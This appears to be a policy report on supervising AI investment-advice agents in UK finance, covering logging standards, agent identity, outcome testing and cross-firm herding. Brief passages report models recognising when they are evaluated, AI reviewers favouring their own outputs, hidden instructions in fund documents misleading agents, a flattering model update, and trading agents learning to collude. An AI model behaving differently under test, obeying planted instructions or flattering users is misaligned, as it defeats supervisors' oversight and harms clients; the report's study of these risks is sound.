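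Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is meant to support the logging duties in the EU's AI Act. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out to national standards bodies for comment in May. Once the EU recognises such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. The German engineering association VDE says the draft covers how to implement logging, which events the deployer needs for monitoring, and how to use risk management to identify the appropriate events.

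That reliance on risk management limits how comparable the logs would be. One firm might treat stale product data as a serious risk and log the date of every charge, while another might treat them as a minor risk and log only the order. Both could follow the standard, but the supervisor could compare only their orders. The flexibility makes sense for standards that cover both medical devices and credit scoring, but finance would need a supplement listing the events every firm must log.

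OpenTelemetry is a free set of software engineering tools and naming rules that companies use to find faults in their systems. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to an agent's identifier, the model it requested, the model that answered and each tool call. To follow a task from one system to the next, OpenTelemetry normally uses a web standard called Trace Context. The first system creates a 32-character code and attaches it to its requests, and each later system passes the code on.

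Many firms could adopt OpenTelemetry quickly because their engineers already use it, but its usual settings suit debugging better than audit. By default, its conventions leave out the text of instructions and messages, which may be sensitive. Firms often keep only a sample of traces to save money, so the trace of a particular client's purchase may be missing. A firm may also assign a new code to a request that arrives from outside, which breaks the link between the two firms' records.

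The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, hosts drafts on agents' identity and audit records, several of which build on the authorisation standard OAuth. A 2020 extension to OAuth already lets a token name both the user and the software acting for her. A later draft describes "transaction tokens", which carry the user's identity and a transaction code through a chain of services, but only within one trusted domain, such as a single company's systems. Anyone may submit an internet-draft, and it lapses after six months unless renewed, so the existence of a draft on agent logs is weak evidence that companies will adopt it.

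The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how an AI system connects to tools and data. If the fund list were available through MCP, every agent would send its request and receive its reply in the same structure, which would make those two log entries much easier to compare. Mills notes that the payment companies Stripe and Square have built MCP connections to their services. He also finds that MCP and similar protocols lack strong identity guarantees, clear structures for mandates and strong audit standards, which he attributes to their general-purpose design. MCP defines the messages between an agent and a tool, but firms can choose whether to store them.

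| Standard | What it would contribute | Status | What it lacks for financial audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | A general model for logging events in AI systems | Final draft by June 2026 | A fixed list of financial events |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | Draft out for comment from May 2026 | Coverage of investment advice, which the Act does not class as high-risk |
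| OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI | Names for agents, models and tool calls; a code that follows a task | In use, but still labelled as in development in early 2026 | Mandates; message content by default; complete retention |
| IETF drafts | Tokens that show who acts for whom | Separate drafts at different stages | An agreed audit record that works across companies |
| Model Context Protocol | A common structure for requests and replies | In wide use, with periodic revisions | Strong identity, mandates and a duty to keep records |

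A regulator could combine these standards. OpenTelemetry could supply the task reference and the names for technical events, an OAuth token the proof of authority, and the ISO standard the general structure. The regulator would then have to write only the financial part, mainly the mandate, the client's circumstances, the product data and the outcome. That would be much less work than designing a format from scratch, and firms could reuse software they already have.

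### The problem of identifying agents

All these formats have a field for the agent, but they cannot guarantee that the entry is true or that two companies will fill it in the same way. The UK has no register of agent operators, and Mills finds that the market is filling the gap with two separate sets of technology. One comes from payments and online commerce, where Mastercard and Visa are piloting purchases by agents, and Stripe and OpenAI have developed a protocol for agents to buy from businesses. The other comes from the systems that large organisations use to control which employees and programs can open which files. The two sets do not work together, and some products within each set do not work with one another.

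Suppose the client's own assistant carries out the £4,800 purchase. His bank identifies the assistant by a token from a card company, while the investment platform identifies it by an entry in a corporate identity system. The two firms' logs record it under different names, so an inspector cannot show from them that the same agent moved the cash and bought the fund. If the client withdraws his permission through the card company, the platform may not find out. Mills warns that under this arrangement the withdrawal of permission will remain inconsistent, each scheme's rules will govern liability, and regulators will see only what the schemes choose to disclose.

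A register of operators could solve part of this problem. Each operator would issue codes for its agents, much as firms now issue codes for their algorithms. This would be more practical than registering every agent, because a firm may create thousands of instances in a day and delete them by evening. The operator's LEI combined with the agent code would be unique worldwide. A platform that received an order from an unknown agent could look up the operator, check that its registration was current and know whom to hold responsible.

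Transaction reporting suggests a way to enforce this. A firm must obtain an eligible company's LEI before carrying out a reportable trade for it, and the new UK rules extend the same principle to individuals' details. Platforms could refuse orders from agents without a registered operator. This would exclude some legitimate users, such as a hobbyist with no LEI who runs an open-source assistant on his own computer, so the register would need a simple route for individuals. Registration would prove only who operates an agent, and the agent could still exceed its mandate.

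### Four routes to a trusted agent protocol

Mills recommends that the FCA consider leading the development of a trusted framework for agents, with minimum conditions for valid instructions, verifiable mandates and links to a known identity. He sets out four ways to create the technical rules, which he calls a trusted agent protocol.

The FCA could itself develop a protocol for finance that firms would follow when they build agents. It could write the standards into Open Finance, the planned extension of open banking's data sharing to products such as savings, investments, insurance and loans. It could work through international standard-setters, which would help firms that operate in several countries. Or it could join other UK regulators in a protocol for the whole economy, so that the same agent could switch a customer's energy supplier and mortgage.

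He prefers Open Finance, mainly because the FCA already has a roadmap for it and work has started. It also covers many products, whereas the existing schemes concentrate on payments. A separate industry committee could write the standards with input from the regulator. The standards would then spread with Open Finance, since many firms would join it anyway. He thinks the economy-wide route could bring the largest benefits but might exceed the FCA's powers or capacity. The lack of international agreement is an obstacle to the international route, and elsewhere in the review he expects no global consensus on AI regulation by 2030.

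Mills concedes that the main drawback of Open Finance is timing, since agents may spread into savings and investments before the standards exist. Open Finance would also leave a gap in audit. It would govern agents that use data shared between firms, but the agent in the worked case belongs to the investment firm and uses data the firm already holds, so it could buy funds for years without falling under the standards. The standards would help with the client's outside assistant, but the firm's internal records would still depend on the general record-keeping rules.

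He also considers the direct protocol viable and would accept the two in sequence or in parallel. Starting with a short protocol seems better. The FCA could first settle identifiers, mandates and the task reference, apply them to regulated firms' own agents, and extend them to Open Finance when it is ready.

### A fixed format or a required outcome?

Mills shares the FCA's preference for broad duties and wants the agent framework to be targeted and based on principles. For records, a principle might require every firm to be able to explain any action by its agents. That would work for a single complaint, but comparing the thirty logs would still require a common format, because each firm could satisfy the principle in a different way.

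The best argument against a fixed format is that AI changes faster than reporting rules do. The FCA published its new transaction reporting rules in August 2026, and firms have 20 months to prepare. Mills counted more than 20 frontier models released during the roughly eight months of his review. If the format became outdated, firms might still fill in every field correctly but fail to record the important events.

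Small firms have a different objection, which is that a standard would cost them more per client. Suppose it costs £20,000 a year to produce records in the standard format. A firm with 200 clients would pay £100 per client, and a firm with 200,000 clients would pay 10p. Mills expects smaller firms to need simpler interfaces and longer transition periods for structured data. However, the lack of a standard also costs them money, because they have to deal with each platform's separate requirements, and he thinks proprietary standards favour incumbents for that reason. Many small firms will buy their agents from suppliers, who could build in the format once for all their customers. The FCA could encourage this by publishing free software that checks whether a file meets the standard.

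Large companies may also shape the standard to suit themselves. Mills points out that a bank could build an MCP connection that technically complies but exposes as little as possible. In a committee, a large model provider might argue that the exact model version is a trade secret, or a bank might propose a mandate format that only its own app can produce. These companies can send staff to every meeting, which a ten-person advice firm cannot do. The dispute over trade codes shows that even an open consultation can leave an awkward arrangement in place when changing it would be expensive for one side. An industry committee would therefore need seats for small firms and consumer groups, and the FCA would have to keep the final decision on the fields it needs for supervision.

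Audit trails could follow the rules for trading venues, which may organise their order records as they like but must provide the details in a prescribed format when the FCA requests them. A firm could then change its agent software every month, provided it could still export about a dozen core fields. Firms would label each file with the version of the standard it follows, and they could add fields for new technology without waiting for the FCA to revise the core.

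An export rule works only if the firm has stored the facts, so it would have to come with the minimum list of records. Conversion can also introduce mistakes, and a hash chain would protect only the original log, so firms should keep both the original and the converted copy.

The FCA could test a draft format cheaply before imposing it. It could give ten firms of different sizes the same invented client and faulty fund list, have them run their agents in a test environment, and ask for the exported records. If a single program could reconstruct all ten purchases and find the wrong charge in each, the format would be good enough to use. If the program failed on four of them, those records would show which definitions needed more work.

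## How can a supervisor check agents' outcomes inside one firm?

Suppose an investment firm's agent made 50,000 recommendations last year, and 150 of them, or 0.3%, were unsuitable. Even if every recommendation had a complete and accurate audit trail in a standard format, a supervisor could not find the unsuitable ones just by searching the trails. She could see what the agent recommended and what it knew about each client, but somebody would still have to judge whether each recommendation suited the client.

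That judgement is part of outcome testing, which means checking what happened to customers rather than whether the firm followed its procedures. Procedures are easier to count than outcomes. Frost reports in *The poor practices found in FCA's ongoing services review* that the FCA collected data from 22 of the largest advice firms and found that they had carried out suitability reviews in the "vast majority" of cases. But a firm could carry out every review on time and still recommend the wrong fund each time.

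### Reading a sample of files

Supervisors have traditionally used file review, in which an experienced reviewer reads the client's circumstances and the recommendation, then rates the advice as suitable, unsuitable or unclear. For its *Assessing Suitability* review, published in 2017, the FCA checked 1,142 pieces of pension and investment advice from 656 firms. It rated 93.1% suitable, 4.3% unsuitable and 2.5% unclear. Those figures give a rough human benchmark for agents. The FCA learned a lot about the sector but very little about any one firm, because it checked fewer than two files per firm on average.

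A reviewer can only judge what is in the file. When the FCA reviewed advice telling members of the British Steel Pension Scheme to give up their guaranteed pensions, it rated 47% of the advice unsuitable and 21% suitable. It couldn't judge the other 32% because the files were missing too much information. Good audit trails should reduce that share, but they won't help if the agent never asked the client an important question.

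The number of files an inspector needs to read depends on how rare unsuitable recommendations are. If a share *p* of recommendations is unsuitable, the chance that *n* randomly chosen files are all suitable is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a share of 0.3% and 1,000 files, that is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The inspector therefore needs about 1,000 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one unsuitable recommendation.

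| Share of advice that is unsuitable | Chance that 100 files include a case | Files needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 26% | 998 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

Finding one case does not show how many there are. If the inspector read 1,000 files and found three unsuitable ones, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.06% to 0.9%, or 30 to 440 of this firm's clients. To estimate the rate to within 0.1 percentage points, she would need to read about 9,300 files. At two hours each, even the first 1,000 would take one reviewer more than a year.

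She can find errors by checking far fewer files if she knows where to look. Human advisers make mistakes one at a time, but a bad instruction to an agent affects every client it serves until someone corrects it. Suppose all 150 unsuitable recommendations came from a single week, after the firm rewrote the agent's instructions. The agent made about 960 recommendations that week, so nearly one in six was unsuitable, and checking 18 random files from that week would give her a 95% chance of finding at least one. She could identify that week only if the firm had logged the change. However, a sample focused on suspicious weeks would overstate the error rate for the whole year.

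### Letting an AI review every file

An AI reviewer could read all 50,000 files within days, so nobody would have to choose a sample. The FCA has already cited a narrower tool of this kind as good practice, according to Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*. The tool reviews call recordings to check whether customers mentioned possible signs of vulnerability.

Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of unsuitable recommendations and wrongly flags 2% of suitable ones. It would flag 135 of the 150 unsuitable recommendations, along with 997 suitable ones. Staff would then have 1,132 files to read, 12% of which would contain unsuitable advice. That is about as much reading as the random sample required, but it would uncover 135 cases instead of about three.

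The 15 missed cases are harder to find. They would be among nearly 49,000 files that the AI had passed, and an inspector would have to read almost 9,000 of those for a 95% chance of finding even one. She could more easily estimate the AI's detection rate by planting files. Experts could write 200 unsuitable cases, mix them in with the real ones and count how many the AI flagged. If it flagged 180, its true detection rate for cases of that kind would probably be between 85% and 94%.

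Planted cases only cover mistakes that the experts thought of, and an AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the agent. In the worked case, a reviewer that relied on the stored fund charge of 0.45% would pass the £4,800 purchase, just as the agent's own limit check did. The reviewer needs the fund manager's figure from a separate source. Hidden instructions for AI systems in a fund document could also mislead both the agent and the reviewer.

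A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent may favor the agent's work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models judging summaries tended to score their own higher than those by other models or people, even when human judges considered them equally good. The study tested models that are now several generations old, but a supervisor could easily avoid the problem by using a different developer's model as the reviewer. She should also repeat the planted-file test after every update to the reviewer, because a more lenient reviewer could make a firm's advice appear to have improved.

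### Test clients and matched pairs

A test client is an invented customer profile submitted to an advice service to see what it recommends. Regulators used the idea long before AI. In 2012 the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, arranged 231 visits by mystery shoppers to six banks and building societies. Advisers gave unsuitable advice in 11% of the visits, and in a further 15% did not gather enough information to be sure their advice was suitable.

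Each of those visits needed a trained shopper and an appointment, whereas a supervisor can put thousands of profiles to an agent overnight. The supervisor can also decide the right answer in advance. For the saver who needs her £20,000 for a house deposit in six months, recommending a share fund is wrong. The supervisor should run the profile many times because the agent's answers vary. If the agent recommends a share fund in 6% of runs, a single run has a 94% chance of missing the fault.

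Test clients are especially useful for finding questions that the agent fails to ask. The saver might mention the deposit only if the agent asks when she will need the money. In a file review, a client who was never asked looks the same as one who had no plans for the money.

Tests with customer profiles cannot show how often an agent harms real clients. If an agent fails 10 out of 200 profiles, its error rate with real clients is 5% only if they resemble the profiles, and a supervisor who is looking for faults will choose difficult ones. Real clients also make spelling mistakes, contradict themselves and change their minds. The supervisor could make the test more realistic by basing the profiles on anonymised conversations from the firm's logs.

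An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked the test about 83% of the time, and later models may do better. A dishonest firm could also send any account it suspected of being a test to a more careful version of its agent. The supervisor could help expose this by comparing test results with the files of real clients in similar circumstances.

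Matched pairs are test clients who differ in only one trait. An inspector might give an agent two test clients aged 40 with the same income, savings and goals, one named James and the other Sarah, and compare how much of each client's money it puts into share funds. Because nothing else differs, a consistent gap must come from the name.

A small gap could still be due to chance. Suppose the agent recommends a share fund to James in 60 out of 100 runs and to Sarah in 50 out of another 100. The real difference could plausibly be from 4 points in Sarah's favour to 24 points in James's. With 1,000 runs each and the same percentages, the plausible range would narrow to about 6 to 14 points in James's favour.

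Some differences in recommendations are fair. An agent should usually recommend less risk to a 70-year-old who will soon spend her savings than to a 30-year-old who will not. When comparing recommendations by age, the inspector therefore has to decide how large a gap the clients' needs can justify. Comparing real clients is even harder, because two people with the same income may differ in ways the firm never recorded, such as their debts, health or family support.

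### What controlled tests of AI advice have found

Researchers have already used both methods on general AI models. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 invented investors who differed in risk preference, home country, interest in sustainability, gender and investment experience. The models generally adjusted risk to the investor, and larger models did so better than smaller ones. The portfolios' past performance was similar to that of professionally managed ones. The researchers found no evidence of the gender discrimination that is common in human advice.

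The performance result may overstate the models' skill, because they were trained on text that described which investments did well in the years tested. The suitability results avoid this problem because they depend on the client's profile, not on the market.

*Biased Echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) was more critical. Its four studies measured whether models' recommendations were concentrated in particular countries or industries, chased recent trends, favoured actively managed investments or cost too much. The models increased investors' risk on all five measures, and instructions meant to correct the biases only partly worked. The two papers are compatible, because a portfolio with the right proportion of shares for a client would pass a supervisor's check of overall risk even if nearly all those shares were in American technology companies.

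Factual mistakes can make advice unsuitable too. In November 2025 Which?, a UK consumer organisation, published a test of six AI tools on 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. Experts scored the answers, and overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. One question asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, although the limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not point out the mistake, so a client who followed their answers could have paid in too much. Developers have since replaced the models in all these tests, but the question is still a good template for a supervisor because clients often have wrong assumptions.

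*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 64 participants discussed investments with AI advisers. The AI often matched human advisers at finding out what participants wanted, but struggled when their wishes conflicted. When it misunderstood a participant, its advice had little effect or steered them towards unsuitable investments. Participants were also more satisfied with an extroverted AI adviser, even though it gave worse advice. Client satisfaction scores are therefore poor evidence that a firm's agent gives good advice.

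### Complaints, later results and luck

A supervisor can also track real clients after they receive advice and count their complaints, losses and withdrawals. This is the only method that covers what happened to them, including problems that nobody thought to test. It is slow, and complaints reveal only the harm that clients notice. The client in the worked case complained because his statement showed a charge of 0.62%. If he hadn't read it, the firm would have recorded one fewer complaint, even though the charge was the same.

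Another objection is that a good investment result may be due to luck and a bad one to market movement. Averaging results across more clients does not solve this. If an agent recommends the same share fund to 1,000 people in the same week and the market falls by 20%, all 1,000 lose money, however well the fund suited them. In a rising market, an agent that puts everyone into risky shares would get excellent results, even if those shares were unsuitable for many of them.

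The law requires suitability to be judged as of the time of the advice, which removes this problem because later market movements cannot change the verdict. The FCA similarly acknowledges in its Consumer Duty guidance that firms cannot protect customers from every poor outcome, including losses from investment risks that the customer understood and accepted.

Reviewers find it hard to ignore a result once they know it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave people descriptions of decisions, many of them medical. People rated the same decision more highly when it turned out well. A supervisor can reduce this bias by hiding the fund's later performance from the people reviewing the files.

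Later results are still useful if the supervisor chooses ones that depend less on the market, such as total charges, penalties for leaving early and how soon clients withdrew their money. Suppose 8% of the agent's clients sold a long-term investment within six months, compared with 3% of similar clients of the firm's human advisers over the same period. Both groups faced the same market, so the market can't explain the gap. The agent may be failing to ask clients about upcoming expenses, which an inspector could check in the files of those who sold.

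### What exposed faults in earlier automated advice

Supervisors were inspecting automated advice well before today's AI agents existed. These services, often called robo-advisers, typically use a questionnaire and fixed rules to choose a portfolio for each customer from a small range. In 2018 the FCA reviewed seven firms that managed investments online and three that gave advice only through automated channels. Many of the online managers did not properly assess clients' knowledge and experience, objectives or capacity for loss. Most also described their services and fees unclearly. An inspector could find such faults by working through the website as a customer and comparing its questions with the suitability rules.

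The SEC's examinations division published similar findings in November 2021. It had sent deficiency letters to nearly all the robo-advisers it examined, most often about their compliance programmes, portfolio management and marketing. Some relied on only a few facts about each client. Many had not tested whether their platforms' advice suited clients' objectives. The examiners found these gaps in the firms' questionnaires, policies and testing records, which showed weak controls but not how many clients had lost out.

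Two enforcement cases needed evidence from deeper inside the firm. In June 2022 three Charles Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges over a robo-adviser that held between 6% and 29.4% of each portfolio in cash. Schwab had told clients that it used a disciplined method to set the amount of cash. Its own analyses showed that, under most market conditions, the cash would leave clients with less money for the same level of risk. Schwab's bank earned interest by lending the cash out. Test clients would have revealed the cash holdings, but the SEC needed the internal analyses to show what Schwab knew about the cash's effect on clients' returns.

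In April 2023 Betterment agreed to pay $9 million over a service that sold investments at a loss to reduce clients' tax bills. According to the SEC, Betterment had not told clients that it changed its software to scan some accounts every two days instead of daily, or that the software had a programming constraint. Two coding errors also stopped the software from using losses in some accounts. Between 2016 and 2019, more than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits. Betterment neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

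Betterment's clients lost about $160 per account on average, and few would have noticed the missing tax saving. A file review would probably have missed the fault too, because the investments themselves could have been suitable. The SEC based its findings on differences between what Betterment told clients and what its software did. An inspector could check an AI agent in the same way, by comparing the firm's marketing with the agent's instructions, its change history and a sample of its actions.

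### Live testing and appointed experts

The FCA can also watch a firm test an AI system on real customers through AI Live Testing, which it runs with a technical partner, Advai. The FCA planned two groups of about five to ten firms each, the first starting in October 2025, and promised an evaluation report after about 12 months. It said the second group could begin testing in April 2026. A separate scheme, the Supercharged Sandbox, serves firms that are still experimenting.

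Live testing allows a fairer comparison than following customers afterwards. A firm could randomly assign half of a group of willing customers to the agent and half to its existing service. The two halves would then be alike on average, even in ways the firm had not recorded, so a large difference in results would probably be due to the service. Small trials can miss rare faults. If 0.3% of the agent's recommendations were unsuitable, and 300 customers each received one recommendation, there would be a 41% chance that all 300 were suitable. Firms volunteer for live testing and know that the regulator is watching, so their results may be better than the sector's.

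When the FCA suspects a problem, it can order a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person, under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The firm pays, whether it hires the expert or the FCA does. An expert with access to the code, instructions and logs could replay past decisions and work out how many clients a fault had affected. Few supervisors have the time to do this themselves. In the US, settlements can require similar reviews. One required Schwab to hire an independent consultant to review how it described its robo-adviser.

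Such a review covers a set period and set questions, so it may not cover the version of the agent that the firm installs the following month. An expert who hopes for more work from the industry also has a reason to be lenient. The FCA can limit this risk by choosing the expert itself and asking for the test files as well as the conclusions.

### What supervisors now ask of firms

None of these methods works well if the firm has done no testing of its own, and only about half the firms in the UK regulators' 2026 survey reported ongoing monitoring of their AI. The FCA mainly explains what it wants to see through its examples of good and poor practice, published in October and updated on 1 December. It drew some of them from AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox. The examples include a warning about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance'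 on AI providers*). For outcome testing, that means a firm still needs to run tests on its own customers and products, even if its supplier provides an accuracy score.

The FCA's November update on agents reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible for meeting regulatory obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) says that, in the FCA's view, being unable to explain a model does not excuse a firm's non-compliance.

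The law firm Kennedys has tried to turn these expectations into a list of evidence. Its *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* advises firms to be able to show who owns each AI process, who approved it before launch and how they control changes. It also advises them to record how they considered customer outcomes in design and testing, and how they find and put right poor outcomes. An inspector could use these records to check whether a firm retested its agent after rewriting the agent's instructions.

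David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said the FCA's examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). His complaint is partly justified for testing, where a firm needs to know how many test clients to use and what error rate is too high. Firms may have to work this out soon. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers have warned the FCA is ready to act on failings it has detected at more than 200 firms, though lawyers who advise on compliance gain when clients take such warnings seriously.

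The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, has written a toolkit to help supervisors examine firms' use of AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes the toolkit's three layers, which IOSCO published on 25 May. The first helps supervisors decide which areas deserve closer attention. The second offers sample examination questions on governance, outside suppliers, disclosure, and record-keeping and reporting. The third suggests indicators of how firms use AI and ways to collect them, from surveys and data requests to on-site inspections.

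The toolkit covers agents and older kinds of AI, but it is non-binding and does not prescribe methods. Its four areas concern how a firm manages, describes and records its AI, and customer outcomes are not a separate area. A supervisor who followed it closely could learn that a firm had a testing policy, a responsible manager and good records, but still not know whether the agent's advice was good. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026), IOSCO will next review industry practice in governance, disclosure and record-keeping, so that review may not cover customer outcomes either.

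An inspector could fill this gap herself by adding a small test to an ordinary visit. She could ask the firm for its test clients, the answers it expected and the results for each version of the agent, then run the agent on 50 profiles the firm had never seen. If the agent passed 98% of the firm's profiles but only 80% of hers, the firm had probably tuned it to its own test. She could then start by reading the files of clients similar to those the agent got wrong.

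## Which harms appear only across many firms, and what is the evidence for them?

An agent can pass every test inside its own firm and still add to a harm that no single firm causes. Suppose the agents at thirty firms each advise 2,000 clients to put £5,000 into the same small-company fund. Each investment is modest, and an inspector reading the files finds every recommendation suitable. But together the clients have put £300 million into the fund. If poor results then lead all thirty agents to recommend withdrawing in the same week, the fund's manager has to sell shares that few people want to buy. The share prices fall, and the clients who leave last lose the most.

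Herding is one of four harms that build up across firms. The second is that a supplier's update can change the advice at many firms on the same day. The third is that if one agent misjudges a customer, every other agent may misjudge him too. The fourth is that agents that trade or set prices may learn to stop competing, or to manipulate prices, without anyone telling them to. Most of the evidence for all four comes from theory, simulations and laboratory tests, and very little comes from real markets.

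### Herding through shared models and data

Two firms' agents may give the same advice because they run on the same model, because their models were trained on largely the same text, or because they use the same recent data. They may also agree because the advice is right, so researchers who want to measure shared weaknesses look at mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest laboratory test, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. A firm that switches to a rival supplier's best model may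 therefore gain less variety than it expects.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about real events. The correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors move together perfectly.

A correlation that high leaves little variety. If *N* forecasters' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, their combined forecast is only as accurate as one from *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between agents on the same model, so ten of them were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. The table applies the formula to thirty advice firms.

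| Correlation between the firms' errors | Number of independent advisers the thirty firms are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

These tests used exam questions and forecasts, so nobody knows which row describes automated advice. Tests of portfolio advice are fewer and measure different things. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) asked models to pick shares. Microsoft was among the three largest investments for every model, and Apple was in the top two for six of them. Qwen-Plus put 31.57% of the money into Apple, while Llama-3.1-405B showed no preference for it, so the models' preferences overlapped but were not identical.

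*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested how much a client's circumstances affect the advice by asking four OpenAI models to build portfolios from 20 products for 1,000 invented clients. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight in predicting the portfolio, and income accounted for very little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used more of the client's profile.

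The study also scored how alike the clients' portfolios were. Suppose one client has half her money in a global share fund and half in bonds, and another has half in the same share fund and half in cash. The overlap is 50%, and the two portfolios total 150% when the overlap is counted once, so the score is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. For GPT-5.4 the average score was 0.36. It rose to 0.43 when the model had to search the web first, which is roughly equivalent to raising the overlap from 53% to 60% of each client's money. With search, the model spread each client's money more widely but steered different clients towards the same current products. The test compared clients of one model, so it does not measure how alike different firms are. But if agents at many firms search the same web pages, their advice could converge in the same way.

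If agents rely heavily on a client's answer about risk, they could also recommend selling at the same time. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) changed only a household's answer about risk and found that each step on the scale moved the recommended proportion of shares by 19.5 to 28.5 percentage points, depending on the model. If clients with £1 billion between them each became one step more cautious while prices were falling, agents that behaved like these models would recommend selling £195 million to £285 million of shares. Among real households, one step is associated with a difference of only 10.4 points, or £104 million, but the paper treats this comparison as weak, partly because households are slow to change what they hold.

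Shared data can have the same effect even when firms use different models. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave models fake analyst ratings and measured how far the models copied them. The average herding score was about 30%, ranging from 10% to 60% across models. The closest example from a real market comes from *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an exploratory study by the AFM, the Dutch financial conduct regulator. In April 2025 an account on X with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 index of US shares swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%. The market gained and then lost trillions of dollars in value before the White House denied the rumour. The AFM attributes the swing to trading models that reacted in step, but it doesn't estimate how much came from people reading the same post.

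### Reasons to doubt that herding will be worse

In experiments at the Federal Reserve, AI agents relied mostly on their own information and herded less than human participants, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put models into a trading game that usually produces bubbles and crashes when people play it. The models mostly traded close to the asset's underlying value.

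Other simulations suggest the opposite. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders reproduced several human patterns, and the survey describes a simulation of up to 1,000 investor agents in which optimism spread and contributed to bubbles. The results probably depend on what the agents can see. An agent with its own information may rely on it, while an agent shown an analyst's opinion tends to copy it. Advice agents that search the web are closer to the second case.

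Firms also change a shared model's output by adding their own client data, rules and product lists. Two firms with no funds in common can't send clients into the same fund, whatever model they use. Separate product lists protect less against a general move out of shares, because both firms' agents could still recommend selling shares and holding cash.

Human advisers can also all make the same mistake. Many firms gave unsuitable British Steel pension advice without sharing a model. Agents' advice should therefore be compared with the human advice it replaces, but nobody has measured how similar the two are for the same clients.

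Convergence can also benefit clients. If all thirty agents moved clients from funds charging 1.5% a year to a global index fund charging 0.2%, their advice would become more alike, and a client with £10,000 would save £130 a year. The index fund would hold shares in thousands of large companies, so its manager could meet many withdrawals at once more easily than the manager of the small-company fund. A supervisor who finds that advice has become more similar would still need to check what the agents are recommending.

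### One update at many firms

Most firms rent their models, so a supplier can change the advice given by every firm that uses its model without any of those firms deciding to. Each firm may see only a small part of the effect. Suppose thirty firms each advise 100 cautious savers a week, and 2% of the recommendations are too risky. An update then raises the rate to 5%. A typical firm now makes five bad recommendations a week instead of two, but even at the old rate it would make five or more by chance in about one week in twenty. Across all thirty firms, the weekly total rises from 60 to 150, which is very unlikely to be chance.

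According to Mills, an outage, a security breach or a decline in the model's quality at a shared supplier could affect every firm that relies on it. Customers would notice an outage within minutes, but a decline in quality could go unnoticed for months because the agent would still answer fluently.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that one change can reach all of a product's users before the developer understands what caused the problem. For investment advice, the best evidence comes from comparing models from one supplier. In tests by Ross and Lo, the similarity score for clients' portfolios was 0.26 using GPT-4o and 0.36 using GPT-5.4. Firms that moved from the older model to the newer one would have given their clients more similar portfolios without changing their instructions to the model. Neither this laboratory comparison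 nor the GPT-4o episode shows that an update harmed clients of financial firms.

Firms can partly protect themselves by staying on one model version until they have tested the next. If they adopt updates in different months, a fault at the first few firms could also warn the rest. That protection weakens when a supplier retires an old version, because every firm still using it must switch by the same date. An update can also correct a mistake at thirty firms at once.

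The number of firms exposed to any one update is unknown. The UK regulators' survey figures on outside suppliers don't show how many firms use the same version of the same model.

### The same customers failed everywhere

If one lender wrongly rejects a borrower, the borrower can normally try another. Suppose five lenders each reject 10% of sound borrowers by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject only one sound borrower in 100,000. Now suppose all five adopt a single model that wrongly rejects 8%. Each lender is now more accurate, but 8,000 sound borrowers in every 100,000 cannot borrow from any of them.

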